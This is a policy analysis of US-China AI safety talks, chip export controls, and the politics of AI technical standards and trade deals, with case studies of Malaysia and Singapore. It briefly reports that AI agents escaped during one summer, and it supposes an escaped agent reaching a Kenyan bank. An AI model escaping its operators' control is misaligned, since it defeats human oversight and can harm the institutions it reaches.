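Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argued in a Brookings Institution article in the summer of 2026 that the United States should relax its export controls on chips. MacCarthy (2026) restates their case in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*. China's leaders do not want to depend on American chips, because Washington could cut them off at any time, and would rather put up with weaker chips from Huawei for a while. In their view, export controls therefore obtain nothing from China and help its government's drive for self-sufficiency.

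A stronger version of this view is that controls also damage the talks. Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold their country back, and a government that feels under attack is less likely to share information about its weaknesses. The Los Angeles Times reports that Chinese resentment of American containment has repeatedly held up diplomacy. Events in Geneva and Beijing fit this pattern. China used the Geneva meeting to complain about restrictions, and the talks then lapsed. A few months after Washington eased its controls, the two sides agreed in Beijing to resume the talks.

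The events in Shenzhen are the main evidence against the stronger version of the argument. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke thought the Nvidia scandal had ended already faint hopes of cooperation on AI safety. MacCarthy disagreed, and on 13 November he correctly predicted that Washington would tighten its controls and that the dialogue would survive. His own forecast suggests that controls can be bad policy without stopping the two governments from talking.

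The Shenzhen talks are weaker evidence than they seem, though. Xi was hosting the region's leaders that week and wanted to preserve the trade truce, so he had good reasons to receive Trump warmly however angry he was about chips. The damage could show up later, in how much Chinese officials are willing to disclose. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since the scandal. The reason Guo gave, that Beijing sees the administration fighting within itself and does not know whom to talk to, concerns American disunity as much as chips.

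MacCarthy and Schonander's argument has a problem too. Permission to buy American chips should not improve the talks much if China does not want them, and if it does, Washington would be giving up something valuable without asking for a safeguard. The evidence on whether China wants them is mixed, since Beijing has blocked the H200 but protested when it lost rented access to better chips. MacCarthy could reply that the goodwill would come from ending a hostile policy, whatever the chips are worth. The easing of January 2026 is the only test so far. By July, the two sides had agreed to hold talks but had said little about what they would cover.

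### Could chips and safety run on separate tracks?

The remaining view is that the two governments should keep chips out of the safety talks, because they already have enough reason to cooperate. A runaway AI agent or a terrorist with a new biological weapon could harm both countries, whatever chips China is allowed to buy. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before a crisis occurs.

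This best explains why the talks continued while controls tightened, and it is close to how Bessent describes his own policy. China also seems to have its own reasons to care about safety. MacCarthy points to a new report on the risks of advanced AI from a committee of the World Internet Conference, an international group affiliated with China's internet regulator. The committee assesses the threats much as Western experts do, and China did not need an American concession to publish the report.

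Some Americans support talking for less cooperative reasons. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue shows the United States where China is going with AI. Without it, she said, Americans could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Her argument may persuade Washington to keep talking, but a Chinese official who heard it would be inclined to say as little as possible.

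The idea that chip controls and safety talks run on separate tracks does not explain well why the talks have achieved so little. If shared risk were enough to produce cooperation, the two countries would probably have a working incident channel by now, two and a half years after Geneva and after a summer in which AI agents escaped. Distrust is part of the reason they don't. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites experts who see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, but it also reports American accusations that China steals AI technology.

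The tracks also overlap in practice. Bessent runs the AI talks, negotiates over trade and rare earths with the same Chinese vice premier, and campaigned for the chip rule. Trump's efforts to win over Xi delayed that rule for months. The delay is the closest thing in the record to a chip concession, but its purpose was to maintain good relations in general, and China did not have to promise any safeguard in return.

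How far separate tracks can go depends on how much of a burden a safeguard imposes. Suppose China uses resources worth 1 unit to run an incident channel and avoids crises that would do it 5 units of harm. China gains 4 units and needs no chips as an inducement. Now suppose a limit on the largest training runs would make China give up progress worth 20 units for a reduction in risk worth only 5. China would be 15 units worse off, so it would refuse unless the United States offered something worth at least 15. That could be chips or, if China valued American restraint highly enough, an American promise to observe the same limit.

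So far the two governments have agreed only to measures that require little sacrifice from either. Shared risk may well be enough to get the incident channel working and to exchange testing methods. Washington will probably have to offer either chips or limits on its own developers to get Beijing to accept a safeguard that slows China down. Sedensky reports that Trump has so far resisted calls for such limits, saying a slowdown would help China catch up.

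### What to expect in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In early December Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to a report in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). In July, Patrick (2026) had reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that the United States was removing much of the substance from the G20's agenda and treating the summit largely as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

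Trade is likely to come before AI. The truce expires on 10 January, and as of the Shenzhen summit the two governments had not announced when their tariff cuts would begin. A realistic result on AI would be a text that defines what counts as an incident and names the offices that will handle calls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, which suggests Trump might be less willing if Chinese models caught up.

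Trump may soon be less able to offer chips in the talks. If the defence bill before Congress bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, he will not be able to offer them in return for a safeguard. Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, have signalled that they will press for strict chip controls, according to William Yang of the International Crisis Group. He expects China to fall back on restricting rare earths.

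## How technical standards create bargaining power

States also bargain over technical standards. Companies would rather build one product for every market than adapt it for each, so most states gain if they all settle on the same standard. They often disagree about which one, because companies avoid the cost of changing when their own state's practice becomes the standard.

The European Union's first AI standard, EN 18286, sets out how companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, should manage the quality of their work. In June 2021, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up the committee that wrote it. The standard gained legal effect in October 2026.

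### From proposal to market

International AI standards come mainly from SC 42, a joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC, where each country has one vote through its national standards organisation. Any of these organisations can propose a standard. The proposal goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and a few of them supply experts. The American organisation, ANSI, runs the committee's secretariat, which circulates drafts and organises ballots. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, governments are the members, and companies can pay to take part.

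Whoever proposes a standard decides its scope, and therefore what others will argue about. The European Commission has this advantage for standards that support EU law. It sent CEN and CENELEC its first request on AI in 2023, before the AI Act was final, and an amended one in 2025.

#### Drafting

*Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains that industry experts write the technical detail for the EU's product safety laws. Experts who attend every meeting have a lot of influence, as do the convenor, who chairs the meetings, and the editor, who proposes an answer to each comment.

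Standards work takes time and money, so funders have some influence too. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded scheme that supports European experts in this work, lists one of its fellows as a convenor for EN 18286 on its page *Artificial intelligence*. The EU also gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for their work on standards of all kinds. Poorer states often can't afford to send anyone.

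Outsiders cannot easily find out who the drafters work for. The lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that a few large companies dominate the committee. The European Commission replied in February 2026, citing a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) says that 146 of 195 eligible people answered the survey and that it may not be representative. An "independent" expert could also be a consultant with corporate clients. The Commission can see only which national organisation appointed each expert, and the committee's code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations.

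The European Ombudsman responded to a complaint on 27 November 2026. She wants the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more open, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). At present, a foreign government that dislikes a draft European standard may struggle to work out whose interests the draft serves.

#### Voting

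In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC assigned a small group to finish the delayed AI drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that the wider working groups would still see each draft and be able to make final comments. National organisations would then vote in a public enquiry. If they approved the draft, CEN and CENELEC would skip the usual second vote and leave any comments for the next version. This would have given the small group much more control over the first version.

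The national organisations rejected the draft of EN 18286 in January 2026. The draft had too little support both by number of members and when votes were weighted by population, according to ETUC, and it attracted 1,288 comments. The committee scheduled five days of meetings in London in March to deal with objections, and CEN and CENELEC approved a revised text in June. A coalition that can block a draft can therefore force the drafters to negotiate, and the population weighting makes large countries especially valuable members.

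#### Legal effect

Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act requires authorities to presume that a product complies with the relevant legal requirements if it meets a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company can comply in some other way, but it must then show that its method meets those requirements.

Companies that follow the standard EN 18286 are now presumed to meet Article 17 of the EU AI Act, on quality management, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. BSI, the British standards organisation, published the standard on 23 July 2026. Its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) described the standard as providing this presumption, which was premature because the standard had not yet been cited in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy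 Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation to 14 October.

The Commission can refuse to cite a harmonised standard, though it cannot write one itself, and this gives it considerable influence over drafters who want their work cited. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Seven officials are registered as observers on the committee. If the finished standards prove inadequate, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself. Even after the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object.

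#### Testing and certification

Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Providers of certain biometric systems, such as face recognition, can do so only if they have applied harmonised standards for the act's technical requirements. Otherwise, they must pay an approved testing body to do the assessment. Those standards are separate from EN 18286, and most were still drafts in early 2026.

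The testing bodies have some power over which products reach the market and how quickly. They must be established in an EU member state unless the EU has agreed otherwise with another country. Standards also influence the choice of testers because, according to the European Commission's *Article 32* page, a body that meets the relevant harmonised standards is presumed to be qualified.

Large buyers have influence too, since a ministry or a bank can refuse to buy from suppliers that lack a certificate.

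If a mobile phone standard uses a company's patented invention, every manufacturer needs a licence from that company, so ISO, IEC and the ITU ask patent holders to license on reasonable terms. EN 18286 mostly describes management procedures, which leave little to patent, but a standard for checking the location of chips could involve valuable patents.

### International standards in trade law

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade can turn influence in ISO, IEC or the ITU into influence over national laws. Under Article 2.4, a government that needs a technical regulation must base it on relevant international standards if they exist or are nearly finished. The government can depart from them if they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. A similar rule covers testing procedures.

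Peru won a case against the EU under Article 2.4 in 2002. The EU allowed only one species of fish to be sold as sardines, although an international food standard allowed others to carry the name with a suitable label. The WTO's judges required Peru to prove that the international standard would have met the EU's aims, and found that Peru had done so.

A similar dispute could arise over AI. The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, was unsuitable for satisfying Article 17 of the AI Act because its objective and understanding of risk differed from the Act's. A country whose companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could complain that the EU had made them start again.

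A government that challenged EU rules under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade would have trouble winning. The agreement covers goods, while many customers use AI as a service over a network. The EU could also argue that the international standard is inappropriate. The WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019, so a government that loses can block a ruling by appealing. Article 2.4 is still useful in negotiations, because governments don't like to be accused of breaking trade rules.

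Governments also disagree about what makes a standard international. The agreement doesn't name the bodies that qualify. EU trade agreements tend to name ISO, IEC and the ITU. The United States prefers principles such as openness and consensus, which also let organisations based in America qualify. American companies would benefit if foreign governments had to treat those organisations' standards as international.

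### A coordination game

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that states often agree that they need common rules but disagree about which ones. Many arrangements would leave everyone better off than having no agreement, and which one states adopt depends on power. Krasner thought powerful states could decide who takes part, who moves first and what the others lose by refusing.

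Suppose two states must choose between standards A and B, with invented payoffs. If both adopt A, state 1 gets 4 and state 2 gets 2. If both adopt B, state 1 gets 2 and state 2 gets 4. If they don't agree, each gets 1.

The two states get a total of 6 under either agreement and 2 without one, so they gain 4 by agreeing. If they have equal bargaining power and can make transfers to each other, each should end up with 3, which is its no-agreement payoff of 1 plus half the gain. They can reach this split by adopting A and having state 1 transfer one unit to state 2. The transfer could be a concession on another issue, such as access to chips.

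Now suppose state 1 has a large home market, where its companies can do well with A even if nobody else adopts it. Its no-agreement payoff rises to 3. The gain from agreement is then only 2 (6 − 3 − 1), and an equal split gives state 1 a payoff of 4 and state 2 a payoff of 2. Adopting A already gives them these payoffs, so state 1 pays nothing.

| State 1's payoff without agreement | Total gain from agreeing | Final payoffs (state 1, state 2) | Payment if they adopt A |
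|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3, 3 | State 1 pays 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5, 2.5 | State 1 pays 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4, 2 | None |
| 4 | 1 | 4.5, 1.5 | State 2 pays 0.5 |

Moving first can work as well as having a large market. If state 1 adopts standard A and cannot easily change, state 2 must choose between a payoff of 2 from joining and 1 from staying out. State 2 joins, and state 1 gives up nothing in return, even if its own payoff without an agreement was only 1. A slow standards process eliminates this advantage.

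The example also suggests how a standard could get a safeguard adopted. If A included a safety test that reduced state 2's payoff by half a unit, state 2 would still prefer A to staying out (1.5 against 1), and it would tolerate a reduction of up to 1. A state might therefore accept a test as part of a common standard that it would never have adopted alone. But state 1 could just as easily add other burdens in the same way, including requirements that only protect its own companies.

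### European, Chinese and American strategies

#### The European Union

The EU relies on its large market and binding law for bargaining power. EN 18286 gives foreign companies a convenient way to meet part of the AI Act. Some will probably use the same procedures elsewhere, since running two quality systems is expensive.

Delay has been the main weakness. The Commission first requested standards in 2023, and the committee missed its deadlines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) named late standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected, and postponed the rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. These dates no longer depend on whether the standards are ready, so companies can't count on another extension.

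The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports an October proposal by the European Commission to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four. The Commission would set firmer deadlines, make more use of specifications from outside the usual standards bodies, and coordinate Europe's position in international ones. Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal. Four years is a long time in AI, though the process is slow partly because it includes consulting the people the standard will affect.

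The EU sometimes relies on standards drafted by international bodies. ISO and IEC have led the work on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for logging what AI systems do, while CEN and CENELEC considered it in parallel. If the Commission is satisfied with the standard, it could support the AI Act's rules on record-keeping. An American or Chinese delegate to SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, would then have helped write the detail of European law.

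#### China

China has worked hard to gain influence in international standards bodies. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing standards for facial recognition at the ITU. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, partly because they lack the staff to write their own, so a standard that suits Chinese equipment can help Chinese companies win contracts. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) supports more work on AI standards at the ITU, ISO and IEC.

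Counting proposals exaggerates China's influence over technical standards, because not all proposals are adopted. From 2019, Huawei and its partners promoted a redesign of the internet's basic rules at the ITU, but Western governments and internet engineers successfully opposed it. China has more control at home, where the government can make a standard compulsory, as it did in 2025 for the labelling of AI-generated content.

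Chinese companies also spread their practices by giving away models. When the United Arab Emirates and Singapore built national models on Alibaba's Qwen, their engineers adopted its formats and tools without a committee vote.

#### The United States

American government standards for AI are mostly voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, such as its risk management framework. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) directed officials to resist Chinese influence in international bodies and criticized Chinese attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

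The newer American approach is to sell AI technology in complete packages. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, and the Commerce Department invited proposals from groups of companies for 90 days from 1 April 2026. According to Fudan University, a package covers chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. A "pre-set" group must cover the whole range and always have products ready to sell, while an "on-demand" group forms for one deal and supplies only what that deal requires. The Commerce Secretary selects the groups after consulting the Secretaries of State and Energy, among others.

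A country that buys such a package also acquires American interfaces, security practices and ways of working. Its engineers learn them, and its later purchases have to be compatible with them. In the coordination game, this amounts to getting state 2 to install A before anyone has negotiated over B. Selling a package is quicker than setting a European standard, and foreign delegates have no vote on it.

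The effect could be weaker than the US government hopes, because buyers can run Chinese open-weight models on American chips, and many already do. Analysts at Fudan University describe the programme as a way of tying countries to the United States. Working at a Chinese university may influence their view, but American officials also present the programme as a way to extend American leadership in AI.

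The published description of the packages includes cybersecurity but no requirement to test a model's capabilities before release. Since the Commerce Secretary selects the groups, the department could make such testing a condition of selection. The buyer would then get a tested model without having to ask for one.

### Clauses in trade agreements

Governments sometimes bargain over standards directly. The trade agreement that the United States and Malaysia signed in October 2025 commits Malaysia to admit American goods without further conformity assessment if they meet US or international standards. Malaysian regulators would be in a weak position if they later wanted to repeat an American test on an AI product that the clause covers.

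In a joint statement of August 2025, the United States and the EU said they would make it easier to accept each other's conformity assessments in more industries and encourage their standards organisations to work together. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to countries of concern. The United States would try to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place. This comes close to exchanging chips for a standard, although the standard concerns security rather than model safety.

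Trade rules on source code could affect the safety testing of AI models. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars governments from demanding source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of import, but regulators can still request them for a specific investigation or inspection. The EU's recent digital trade agreements, including one signed with Singapore in 2025, contain a similar ban but leave more room for conformity assessment. The EU wording would make it easier for a government to examine every advanced model before admitting it. It is unclear whether either kind of clause covers model weights, which are neither source code nor an algorithm in the usual sense.

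### How much safety gets through

#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to include risks to other people in its risk assessment. The organisation must also adopt an AI policy, act on the risks it finds, audit its own work and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and informing users about incidents. The organisation decides which controls apply to it and must justify leaving any out.

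The standard doesn't specify which dangerous abilities to test for, what result would be unacceptable, or when a developer should delay a release. It also doesn't require developers to give outside evaluators access. Two companies could both hold certificates even if one tested thoroughly whether its models could help with cyberattacks and the other barely tested for this.

Anthropic obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025. The certificate was of little use in the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, because auditors for that standard check whether a company has a sensible process, while the government wanted to know whether a particular filter worked.

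The certificate still has some value. A company without anyone responsible for risk is unlikely to handle a dangerous model well, and the required records would help an inspector. As a concession in a chip deal, though, certification would be easy for the buyer to offer and would give the seller little assurance.

EN 18286 goes further because the law behind it, the AI Act, requires more. Article 17, for example, requires procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. But the standard is mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring, while the dangers that worry the US and Chinese governments come largely from general-purpose models. Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for these models, but the Commission's 2025 request covers only high-risk systems.

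SC 42 may eventually supply better tests. ETUC reports that the committee has approved a new project on evaluating large language models, covering test methods, performance criteria and risk management. Its members were also voting on a project for checking whether an AI system functions correctly. If these projects take as long as the average European standard, they will finish in the early 2030s.

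#### Shared tests

National AI institutes can work faster because they don't need a formal vote. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran their first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1. Later exercises included more countries, and one in 2025 covered AI agents that might leak data or assist fraud. The institutes were mainly comparing methods, and they found that apparently small choices, such as how a question is worded or how many attempts the model gets, can change the result.

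This is useful groundwork for bargaining, because two governments that get different results from the same model can't easily agree on whether it has passed. But the institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has no power to certify anything, and no shared test decides whether a model may enter a market.

Disputes over other issues can also hurt cooperation on testing. In September 2025, the United States and Britain agreed that their AI institutes would work together on measurement and standards, as part of a broader technology deal. The United States suspended the deal that December, reportedly over Britain's position on trade barriers, including its food standards.

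#### Mutual recognition

Under a mutual recognition agreement, each state accepts the other's tests or certificates, even if their rules differ. A 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, for example, lets an American laboratory test telecoms equipment against European requirements, so the manufacturer doesn't have to send it to Europe for testing.

No two governments are known to have agreed to accept each other's tests of advanced AI models. The closest thing is a "crosswalk" that Singapore and the United States published in 2023, which maps Singapore's testing framework to the American risk management framework. A company can use it to avoid some duplicated work, but neither government has to accept the other's results. The AI Act would let the EU approve testing bodies in countries with which it has an agreement, but the EU has announced no such agreement for AI.

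Recognition of test results between countries could become valuable in negotiations. Suppose three countries each want 30 days to test a model before its release. If they test one after another, the developer waits 90 days, but if the other two accept the first country's results, it waits 30. A country with a good testing institute could offer this saving in return for access to the model. The other countries would have to trust it with decisions about their own safety, so they would probably insist on auditing its work and keeping the right to run extra tests.

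### Safety standards as trade barriers

Exporters often suspect that a foreign safety standard exists to protect local companies. The preamble to the WTO agreement, reproduced in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, warns against "a disguised restriction on international trade". The International Trade Centre's *International standards* makes the same point and recommends international standards as a remedy.

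Exporters have several reasons to suspect that AI standards put them at a disadvantage. European companies have more chances to influence a European standard and can find a testing body close to home. A small foreign developer has to pay for documents that a large company's legal department can easily produce. The U.S. rule on chips for China raises a similar concern because only laboratories headquartered in the United States may test the chips.

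The usual reply is that governments are entitled to protect people. The WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* confirms that they may pursue legitimate objectives such as health and safety, provided their measures do not discriminate or create unnecessary obstacles. European developers also have to follow the AI Act, and their complaints helped delay it, so the law is unlikely to be meant to protect them.

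The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is harder to judge. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage the first kind of risk well and the second badly, so the Commission had reason to want a different standard. A critic could answer that the EU might have added a few requirements to the international standard and spared certified companies some of the work.

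A government can make its motives easier to believe by accepting tests from competent foreign laboratories. If it only wants to know whether a model is dangerous, it shouldn't matter much who ran the test, as long as the work was good and the government can check it. If it insists on its own laboratories even when foreign ones are equally reliable, exporters have more reason to suspect its motives. They have even more reason when a government proposes to ban trade with whole countries that lack certification, since that would penalise companies for their governments' choices. Secrecy is the main difficulty with foreign testing of the most advanced models, because a laboratory that can examine a model closely may also learn how to misuse it. Governments are likely to rely on the WTO agreement's exception for essential security if anyone challenges them.

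## What states with less advanced AI ask for and offer

Most governments buy advanced AI from abroad and send few experts to the committees that write its standards. They can't withhold leading chips or models, so they bargain with other things.

### What they ask for

Governments have made each of these requests in public:

- **Chips and compute:** After Washington put Singapore under a licence requirement in November 2026, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, sought continued "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*.
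- **Model access that nobody can cut off:** India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued for dependable access at the G7 summit in June 2026, days after the shutdown of Anthropic's newest models.
- **Training and laboratories:** Kenya's 2024 data centre deal with Microsoft and G42 included an innovation laboratory and training in digital skills.
- **Protection from misuse and accidents elsewhere:** Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which called for cooperation against both deliberate misuse of advanced models and loss of control over them.
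- **Notice of incidents:** A bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would make AI companies report serious incidents to the authorities.
- **Limits on military AI:** In February 2023 more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.
- **Votes in rule-making:** A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven leading international initiatives on AI governance. The Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of developing countries, wants the United Nations to have a central role, because every state has a vote there.

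Export licences can let these states buy chips, but their other requests mostly depend on how foreign developers, governments and armed forces behave, and buying more hardware does little to change that. The planned US–China incident channel, for example, would not oblige either government to warn Kenya if an escaped AI agent reached a Kenyan bank.

### What they can offer or withhold

An offer is worth little if the other side can get the same thing elsewhere. In the earlier bargaining example, the seller gained 40 from a deal and got nothing without one, while the buyer gained 40 over its outside option. Suppose a second country offers the seller a deal worth 30, and the seller has enough chips to supply only one country. The seller's gain from dealing with the original buyer falls to 10, so the two sides' combined gain is 50. To split that equally, at 25 each, the original buyer has to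 pay the seller 15 as well as accept the safeguard.

The table ranks these states' assets from hardest to easiest to replace. The order is a judgement, and countries differ a good deal.

| Asset | What the stronger side could do without it |
|---|---|
| Export enforcement | Stop selling chips to the country, since foreign inspectors need its consent |
| Votes cast as a bloc | Ignore UN resolutions, but risk losing ballots in standards bodies |
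| A large market | Accept lower sales; a small market is much easier to give up |
| Minerals | Develop other mines and refineries, which takes years |
| Energy and land | Build at home or in another host country |
| One government's diplomatic support | Find another government |
| Capital | Borrow or find other investors, except for the very largest sums |
| Data | Collect similar data elsewhere, or keep using copies already made |

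Energy and land could quickly lose value as bargaining offers. On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026). If he imposes it, a country's offer of cheap power will have no value unless the country offsets the tax.

Minerals give a country bargaining power only if it controls a step in the supply chain that others can't easily perform. Indonesia has vast reserves, but its deputy digital minister, Nezar Patria, said it was "nowhere in the global supply chain". He points out in The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says* (2026) that the country's chip-packaging plants import even their gold wire.

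Data is hard to withhold once someone has copied it. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed letting developers train on any lawfully accessed work in return for royalties. The royalties would earn money from the data without requiring India to keep it secret, though India would still have to collect them from companies abroad.

Withholding market access has already helped states obtain a safeguard. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Both governments restored access within weeks, after Musk's social network X had added restrictions or promised further measures. British, European and Californian authorities were pressing the company at the same time, so the two blocks were not the only source of pressure. But Indonesia and Malaysia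 demanded a change in what a model would do, which none of the published chip deals required.

### Malaysia

Malaysia agreed to follow American export controls a year before the United States imposed a new control on it. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for high-performance American AI chips leaving or passing through the country. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* said this effectively made Malaysia an extension of US export controls.

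Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025), signed on 26 October 2025, requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and stop its companies from undermining them. If Washington decides that Malaysia is cooperating, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it applies its own controls. Malaysia's duty would therefore grow whenever Washington adopted a new control, while the United States would owe it nothing specific in return, and the main text does not commit the United States to supplying chips.

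The agreement would also have made it harder for Malaysia to bargain with others. Malaysia would have to consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement that threatened essential US interests, and if it signed a broader trade agreement that did so, the United States could end the deal and restore higher tariffs. Malaysia would also help arrange about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years. It promised in the White House's *Joint Statement on United States-Malaysia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) not to ban or limit exports of critical minerals and rare earths to the United States, a promise that would give up one of its better bargaining assets.

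Malaysia got tariff relief. Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) reports a general rate of 19 percent and no tariff on 1,711 types of goods, which made up about 12 percent of Malaysia's exports to the United States in 2024.

#### Is the agreement in force?

The US-Malaysia trade agreement appears never to have entered into force. To do so, each government must certify that it has completed its legal procedures, and 60 days must then pass. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then called the agreement "null and void", according to Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026), although Malaysia had received no formal notice from Washington.

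The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026) reported that in June the government asked the court to throw out a suit by five opposition MPs over the deal. The government had still not decided on ratification in July, when Johari said he would consult MPs first, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

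On 1 December Johari again relied on the agreement, telling parliament that it included a commitment not to exceed 19 percent, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026). US tariffs on Malaysian goods could reach 28 percent, with 10 percent over forced labour and 18 percent over excess production capacity. That commitment would be weak even if the agreement were in force, because Article 7.4 lets either side impose additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices or protect its economic security.

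Ajay Srivastava of the Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, expects other countries to question such deals. In Business Today's *Tariff ruling triggers first exit* (2026), he asks why a government should keep politically difficult concessions if it would get the same tariff without them and faces more trade pressure anyway. For Malaysia, export control alignment is one of those concessions.

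#### The answer to the November rule

Malaysia complied without much argument. On 18 November Johari said he would tell all 117 approved data centre projects to follow the American rules once Washington had explained them. He also said he had seen no documents showing that tenants had re-exported chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" and promised tighter controls.

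Data centre and cloud projects accounted for 35 percent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites a worst-case estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that the restrictions could reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That loss would be modest, even though the estimate assumes six months of disruption and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction.

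Malaysia's most valuable offer is enforcement, but it needs American information to enforce chip controls well. Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The 2025 permits covered chips leaving or crossing Malaysia, so they gave officials no list of importers. Washington could easily supply one in return for regular inspections, and both sides would benefit.

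### Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Of the other four countries on the November list, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand also chose to talk, with different offers. Brazil's government was still considering its response after the announcement.

#### Singapore

Singapore offered the most. CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties* reported that in February 2025 a minister said the country had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Later that month prosecutors charged three people suspected of giving a false destination for servers. By late November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was talking about "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". Few governments would readily let another state's officials enforce export controls on their territory.

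Wong could make the offer partly because Singapore uses few of the chips it is billed for. The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1 percent of the chips stayed there. Wong said the government knew exactly how companies had deployed those chips.

In return, Singapore has received praise and an invitation. Jacob Helberg of the US State Department said on 1 December that Washington wanted Singapore "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", and that trustworthy companies would keep their access to American technology. The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* mentions no exemption from the licence requirement. An American operator in Singapore can still import chips without a licence, but Singtel, the national telecoms company,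 can't. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, Singtel said it expected little immediate effect because it had already installed two-thirds of the capacity for its AI service.

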